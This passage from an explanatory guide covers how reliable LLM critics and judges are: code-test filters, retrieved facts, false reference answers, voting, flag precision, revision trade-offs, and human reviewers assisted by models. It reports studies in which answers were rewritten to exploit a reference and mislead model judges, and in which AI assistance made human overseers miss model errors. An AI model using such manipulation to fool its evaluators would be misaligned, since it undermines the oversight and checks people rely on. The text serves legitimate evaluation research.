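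The filter corrects only the verdict. When it keeps a rejection because the fix works, the explanation can still name the wrong cause, as these models' explanations often did. A developer can test the explanation too, by working out what it predicts for a new input. One critique of the notebook program might attribute the error to the divisor, and another might attribute it to $3 being added to every order by mistake. Both account for the $52. For an order of 20 notebooks, the wrong divisor would make the total $5 too high, while the added $3 would still make it $3 too high. Running the program with 20 notebooks gives $84 instead of $79, which fits only the first explanation.

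### Looking facts up

Much of the work that people want checked can't be run as code. *CRITIC* (2023) extended testing with outside tools to other kinds of work. A model writes an answer, checks it with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and writes a critique based on the results. If it finds a fault, it revises the answer and checks again, until it finds no faults or reaches a set number of rounds. The model learns the procedure from examples in the prompt and needs no further training.

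A tool supplies evidence, but the model still has to choose what to look up and interpret the result. An improved final answer also doesn't show how accurate the critiques were. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) measures more directly how retrieved facts affect a judge's scores, using 26 answers to factual questions. These answers had been marked wrong against a list of reference answers, but human annotators found them correct. Judges that saw only the references gave them average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

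All 26 answers were correct, so these scores can't show whether the facts also led judges to accept more wrong answers. In the same work, judges compared 624 answers with references and wrongly accepted only five but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For example, if two people wrote a song and the reference names only one, an answer that names the other will look wrong. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

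A source document helps only if the critic uses it properly. GPT-4 missed most of the faulty responses in Kamoi and colleagues' claim-checking task even though it was given the source text. A user can make a document more useful by labelling its parts, as Chen and colleagues did when they added the restaurant's name to each review. Sending only the relevant parts also helps, if the user knows which parts are relevant.

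### When context misleads the critic

Even a sound reference can distract a critic, but it can also help. In *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six models scored 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task. With a model-written reference answer, all six gave the better answer the higher score more often, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

The researchers then had another model alter the worse answer in each pair to take advantage of the reference, without changing the answer's meaning. On these pairs, all six models were less accurate with the reference than without it. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the most, from 64.3% to 59.8%. The other five dropped by less than two points each, so any one of those drops could be chance, although all five models changed in the same direction.

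Most of the drop in accuracy came from the altered answers themselves. Without a reference, DeepSeek-V3, for example, chose correctly in 69.2% of the original pairs and 59.7% of the altered ones. Adding the reference lowered its accuracy on the altered pairs by another 1.7 points. On these pairs, the reference mainly stopped helping.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could locate errors in solutions to olympiad problems, with the official solution as a reference. They rewrote the faulty solutions in the reference's style, using phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be". Judges that had located an error in the original failed to locate it in the rewritten version in 27% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. The corresponding failure rate for unaltered solutions was 8% to 27%. An error is probably harder to find in a solution that looks like a correct one, though rewriting could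 have made some errors harder to find even without a reference.

When judges applied all the criteria in a long scoring guide at once, they reported no more than about 15 faults, even in dialogues with 20 known faults. Applying one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

#### When the reference is wrong

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what happens when the reference itself is wrong. They told 13 models to mark an answer as correct only if it agreed with the reference, then replaced the true reference with a false one. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated person. Each judge saw one answer that agreed with the reference and one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%.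 These are the results for five judges on science questions, where most models did worst:

| Judge | True reference | Unrelated false reference | True reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
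| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

(The two columns for the true reference differ because each kind of false reference had its own set of questions.)

"Accuracy" here means following the reference, whether or not it is true, as the judges were told to do. GPT-4o often followed its own knowledge instead, which is a failure when the judge has to apply an official answer key but could help a user who has supplied a wrong one. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference, so a user who gave it a wrong reference and the same instruction would nearly always get a verdict based on the mistake. The results don't show how often GPT-5 would notice the mistake if someone also asked it to check the reference.

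Changing the instructions did not make GPT-4o reliable. On the science questions with unrelated false references, a stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced its loss of accuracy from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points, but the same request reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points when the false references were plausible. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model rely even more on its own knowledge when a reference strongly conflicts with it.

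The loss almost disappeared when the false reference was the same wrong answer the judge itself had given to the question. The judges could evidently follow instructions, but disagreement with the reference stopped them from doing so. A user is therefore least likely to be warned about a wrong reference when the critic would give the same wrong answer.

### Choosing what to supply

A user should supply context that someone can check without relying on the critic, and use that context to decide only the part of the critique it settles. If a program can run, the user should run it first and give the critic the input, the actual output and the expected output. The test shows whether the program handles that input correctly, so the critic only has to explain any failure.

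When the work is based on documents, the user can give the critic the relevant passage and its source, and ask it to quote the words that the work contradicts. The critic may still misread the passage, but readers can find the quotation in the document and check the critic's claim against it.

A reference answer needs more care, because it can be wrong or incomplete. If a person has verified it, it can confirm that a matching answer is right. If the work doesn't match, the user should check whether it could be another correct answer before treating it as wrong. If a model wrote the reference, the critic should first judge the work without it, in a separate conversation. If seeing the reference then changes the critic's verdict, someone has to check the reference before relying on either verdict.

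A user's hunch about the error, or another model's opinion, is the least reliable kind of context. It is better to leave it out of the first request and compare it with the critique afterwards. If the user suspects step 2 of the notebook solution and the critic also names step 2, the agreement is some evidence that they are right, provided the request didn't mention that step. Otherwise, the critic might just have repeated the suggestion.

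## Combining critiques and deciding when to act on them

Agreement between two critics is evidence that they are right only if one would not have repeated the other's mistake, which matters when taking a vote among several critiques. After the vote, someone has to decide whether the remaining objections are worth checking, whether to change the work, and how much to rely on a person to catch the critics' errors.

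### When a vote helps

Suppose a critic gives the right verdict 70% of the time, and its mistakes vary at random from one attempt to the next. A majority of five attempts is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

Another critic could be right 70% of the time because it always judges the same 70% of solutions correctly and misjudges the other 30%. Its five attempts always agree, so voting leaves its accuracy at 70%. On a hard solution where each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Voting reinforces the verdict the critic usually gives on an item, so it helps only when that verdict is right.

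Kamoi and colleagues tried voting on their dataset of model responses in 2024. They sampled five critiques of each response at a temperature of 0.5 and took the majority verdict, a method called self-consistency. The table compares its F1 score with that of a single critique at temperature 0, on 50 of GPT-4's responses per task:

| Task | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing problems | 63.0 → 64.2 | 81.2 → 82.4 | 74.5 → 83.0 |
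| Checking claims | 82.4 → 75.4 | 67.9 → 61.8 | 22.9 → 27.8 |
| Answering questions | 41.7 → 44.0 | 52.2 → 51.2 | 23.5 → 18.2 |

Five scores rose with the vote and four fell. Only GPT-4's gain on the writing task was significant even at p < 0.1, and nine comparisons would produce about one such result by chance. That gain came from catching three more of the 29 faulty responses and raising one fewer false alarm. On the claim-checking task, GPT-4 caught four of 31 faulty responses with one critique and five with the vote. Voting adds little when a critic usually misses an error, because it will then usually miss it in at least three attempts out of five.

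The researchers also pooled three open-weight models, each with four versions of the request, and took the majority of the 12 verdicts. The vote never matched the F1 score of the best single model. It did worst on Llama 2's responses to the question-answering task, where it caught less than 1% of the errors, while the models individually caught 47%, 19% and 3%. Two of the three models rarely objected, so the third model's objections could seldom win a majority.

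F1 exaggerates the loss, because critics that flag nearly everything score well when most responses are faulty. Flagging all of GPT-4's claim-checking responses, for example, would have given an F1 of 77. But the vote was no more precise there than flagging everything, since about 62% of the responses it flagged contained an error, the same share as in the whole set.

Different models may still share many mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared a Claude Sonnet model, a Gemini model and groups of people on questions about AI oversight. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. A second opinion from a person could therefore add more than one from the other model, although the people were no more accurate.

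#### A case where voting worked

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got better results from voting. Their model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from October 2024, planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. It then critiqued its plan move by move, looking up each move's conditions in the rules, checking whether they held, and writing down where the blocks would be afterwards. If it rejected the plan, it tried again with the failed plan and the critique in its context, up to ten times. A program checked the final plan but gave the model no feedback along the way.

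On 1,000 problems, the share of correct plans rose from about 56% at the first attempt to the following figures:

| Critiques per plan | Correct plans | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| Two | 84.5% | 12,200 |
| Five | 84.6% | 14,000 |

Two critiques did as well as five, which is odd if voting works by averaging out random mistakes. The reason may be that ties counted as rejections, so with two critiques a plan passed only if both approved it. The model's main fault as a critic was approving bad plans, and it rarely rejected good ones. Suppose each critique independently approves a faulty plan 20% of the time. Two critiques both approve it 4% of the time, and a majority of five approves it about 6% of the time. Much of the benefit could have come from making approval harder, which would be the wrong change for a critic that already objects too often.

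There are several possible reasons why voting helped here and not in the earlier tests:

- **The task.** The rules of the block problems settle whether each move is legal. A slip in tracking the blocks may well not recur in the next critique, whereas a critic that lacks a fact about the world will lack it every time.
- **The examples.** The request for a critique contained eight worked examples, and Kamoi and colleagues gave none. But without voting, removing the eight examples lowered accuracy only from 79.7% to 79.5%.
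- **The model.** Gemini 1.5 Pro was newer than the critics in the earlier tests. Self-critique with no voting also helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on block problems, but not the smaller Gemma 2 27B.
- **The score.** Kamoi and colleagues scored verdicts, while Bohnet and colleagues scored the final plan, so a critic that rejected a good plan could still succeed on a later attempt.

No experiment changed only one of these, but the task probably mattered a lot. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the researchers removed the rules from the critique request, to 64.0% when they also removed the numbered checking steps, and to 57.5% when they also stopped telling the model to verify each move. Self-critique was then hardly better than accepting the first plan, so a vote over such critiques would have had little useful information to combine.

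Even a successful critique in this study could overlook the main problem with a plan. In one published run, the model's plan reached the goal in six moves, then tried to pick up a block from the table. The critique correctly stated that the block was on another block, not the table, but didn't mention that the plan was already complete. The next plan lifted the same block off and put it back where it was, and the critique approved it.

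### What a flag is worth

Most users have one critique and want to know whether its objection is likely to be real. That likelihood is the critic's precision, which depends on its hit rate h, its false-alarm rate f, and the share p of the work that is faulty:

precision = ph ÷ [ph + (1 − p)f]

As an illustration, this table applies GPT-4o's HumanEval rates from Jin and Chen to 1,000 programs, 100 of them faulty. The last row adds their test-based filter:

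| Request | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 98 | 236 | 29% |
| With reasons and fix | 100 | 659 | 13% |
| With reasons, fix and filter | 98 | 209 | 32% |

Under the fullest request, GPT-4o's explanations matched the labelled root cause for only 59% of the faulty programs it rejected. At that rate, about 59 of its 759 flags (8%) would be correct and come with the right explanation. The filter would raise this share to about 19% if explanations matched equally often among the flags it kept.

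These percentages change greatly with the share of faulty programs:

| Faulty programs | Verdict only: real | With reasons and fix: real | With reasons and fix: real and rightly diagnosed | With filter: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 29% | 13% | 8% | 32% |
| 25% | 55% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| 50% | 79% | 58% | 34% | 81% |

A developer reviewing code that has already passed good tests is nearer the top of the table, and one reviewing a beginner's first drafts may be nearer the bottom, so a critic that is a nuisance to the first developer could still be useful to the second.

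The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same as the share of faulty programs changes, and that the bugs are like the ones planted in HumanEval. The filter's rates come from a separate run that had slightly fewer false alarms even before filtering. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates instead, and 10% of programs faulty, about 23% of flags would be real under the fullest request and 55% after the filter.

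How much a second critic's flag helps depends on how often the two critics make the same mistakes. If both had GPT-4o's verdict-only rates and made their mistakes independently, 61% of the programs that both flagged would be faulty, compared with 29% with one critic. If the second critic always repeated the first one's verdicts, the figure would stay at 29%.

The same calculation applies to approvals. With a verdict-only request, GPT-4o would approve about 667 of the 1,000 programs, and only two or three of those would be faulty, so its approvals would be much more informative than its objections. The opposite is true of a critic that seldom objects. If 10% of answers were wrong and Claude Opus 4.6 judged them at its rates on Elasky and colleagues' grid puzzles (3% false alarms and 51% missed errors), roughly two thirds of its objections would be correct, but more than 5% of the answers it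 approved would be wrong.

Whether a flag is worth checking also depends on the consequences of missing an error. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always shows whether the flag is real, and a bug that gets through takes up two hours later. Checking saves time on average if more than 10 ÷ 120, or about 8%, of flags are real. All three versions of the request exceed this threshold when 10% of programs are faulty, but none does when 1% are.

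### When revising pays

Acting on a false objection does more harm than reading it. For example, a model that accepts the false claim that the notebook discount covers delivery will change the correct total of $49 to $48. Each line of the new solution follows from the last, so checking the arithmetic won't expose the error that the revision introduced.

Let a be the share of answers that are right before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it damages. Then

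accuracy after revision = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Revision improves accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it damages:

(1 − a)r > ad, which is the same as a < r ÷ (r + d)

Suppose revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and damages 10% of right ones. Revision then raises accuracy only if fewer than 75% of the answers (0.3 ÷ 0.4) were right at first. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right at first, revision repairs 120 and damages 60, so 660 are right afterwards. If 900 are right at first, it repairs 30 and damages 90, so only 840 are right afterwards. Accuracy falls in the second case, even though the critic and the reviser are equally good in both, because fewer answers are wrong to begin with and more right ones can be damaged.

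This helps explain why self-correction has a mixed record. Before Kumar and colleagues trained it, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed over three times as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Bohnet and colleagues had much better conditions, because only a little over half of the first plans were right and the critic rarely rejected a good one. On their test problems with three to seven blocks, self-critique without voting raised accuracy from 57.2% to 79.5%. When a program supplied verdicts that were always correct, accuracy reached 92.7%.

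The inequality gives equal weight to repairing an answer and damaging one. If breaking a working program is twice as bad as leaving a faulty one alone, the right side doubles, and the break-even point in the example falls from 75% to 60%. A user can estimate r and d by revising a small set of answers whose correctness is known, then apply the condition separately to easy and hard questions.

It is often safer to keep both versions until evidence other than the critique favours one. For a program, running both on the same tests, as Jin and Chen's filter does, lowers d without changing the critic.

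### How well people catch the mistakes

The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. This works only if the person notices when the model is wrong, and assistance from a model may make that less likely.

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. Some people worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. A third arrangement had Gemini divide the question into parts and fill in suggested answers. Three people judged each question under each arrangement, and the most common answer counted:

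| | Accuracy on all questions | Where the model alone was wrong | Where the model alone was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Claude) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Suggested answers to parts (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with assistance were much less likely to be right where the model was wrong. Claude alone was wrong on about 347 of every 1,000 questions. People who worked by themselves got about 127 of these right, and people who saw Claude's candidates got about 71 right. Someone who measured only overall accuracy would miss this drop of almost half in the model errors that a human check could correct.

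Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On a set of questions about deception, people chose from a list of candidate answers without seeing which one Claude preferred. When Claude's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time.

The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups or the sessions might explain part of the fall. The split into right and wrong is also based on answers the models gave separately, which may differ from the suggestions people saw. Finally, people saw proposed answers and rationales, whereas a critique would have given them reasons to doubt an answer. A false critique could mislead people in a similar way, but this study didn't test that.

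Confidence was not a reliable way to decide whom to believe. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Claude's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68%. Agreement among the three people was higher for the right answer only 64% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's. Even when they picked the best rule for each of 260 combinations after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

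People may miss errors partly because they examine an argument less closely when they like its conclusion. In Park and colleagues' study of moral explanations, 800 participants looked for an error and rated how far they agreed with the model's conclusion and whether they would trust the model with similar judgements. Those who agreed more tended to trust the model more (a correlation of 0.82) and to report fewer errors (−0.29). The second correlation could also arise because some participants agreed less after finding an error.

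The confident wording made errors harder to notice, but it didn't change how much people said they trusted the model. Asking reviewers whether they trust a critic is therefore a poor test of whether they are checking its critiques. Someone who already suspects that the work is bad may also accept a critique's false objection too readily.

#### Assistance that people can check

A study of court documents had a better result. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment for the other side, but staff first have to confirm that the documents meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had already granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it altogether. Court attorneys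 spend an average of about four minutes on a case, and the files are about 55 pages long.

The researchers built an assistant that reports whether a case meets each of seven requirements, such as whether the debt collector sued within four years of the last payment. It finds and verifies relevant passages in the documents, then writes its recommendation from them. The reader sees these passages highlighted in the original file.

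In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The assistant helped most with requirements that involved a lot of searching, reducing errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time than court staff do, so Worledge and colleagues consider the test conservative.

Citations may explain some of the difference from Shi and colleagues' results. A law student who doubts a payment date can check the highlighted line, but a rationale for one of three answers may give the reader nothing to check. But the people and tasks also differed, and neither study compared the same assistance with and without citations. An average gain can hide a loss on cases where the assistant is wrong, as it did for people who used Gemini's suggestions. Anyone who introduces such a tool should measure those cases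 separately.

### What to accept, check and discard

For important work, the reader should write down a verdict before seeing the critique. Shi and colleagues suggest this as a way to preserve independent judgement, although they did not test it. The reader can then take the objections one at a time:

1. **Accept** an objection when something other than the critic confirms it, such as a failed test, a recalculation or a passage in the source. Accept the proposed fix only after checking it too.
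2. **Check** an objection that names a step, an input or a requirement but has no confirmation yet. If there isn't time to check them all, start with those where an error would cost most.
3. **Discard** an objection that fails its check or relies on a requirement nobody stated. If it is too vague to check, ask once for the exact step or a failing example, and discard it if the critic can't supply one.

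A vote among critics can help to decide which objections to check first, but it can't replace the check. Here is how the procedure applies to four objections to the notebook solution that charges $52:

| Objection | What the reader finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 divides by five, but 25% is a quarter. | 60 ÷ 4 = 15 | Accept the diagnosis, then recalculate the total |
| Step 3 should give $45, not $48. | 60 − 12 is 48 | Discard the diagnosis, but find out where $45 came from |
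| Only two notebooks earn the discount. | The shop discounts all of them | Discard |
| The method is unsound. | The objection names no step | Ask for the step, and discard if there is none |

The second objection shows why rejecting the critic's explanation doesn't mean the work is correct. A reader who asks how the critic got $45 will find the wrong divisor one step earlier.
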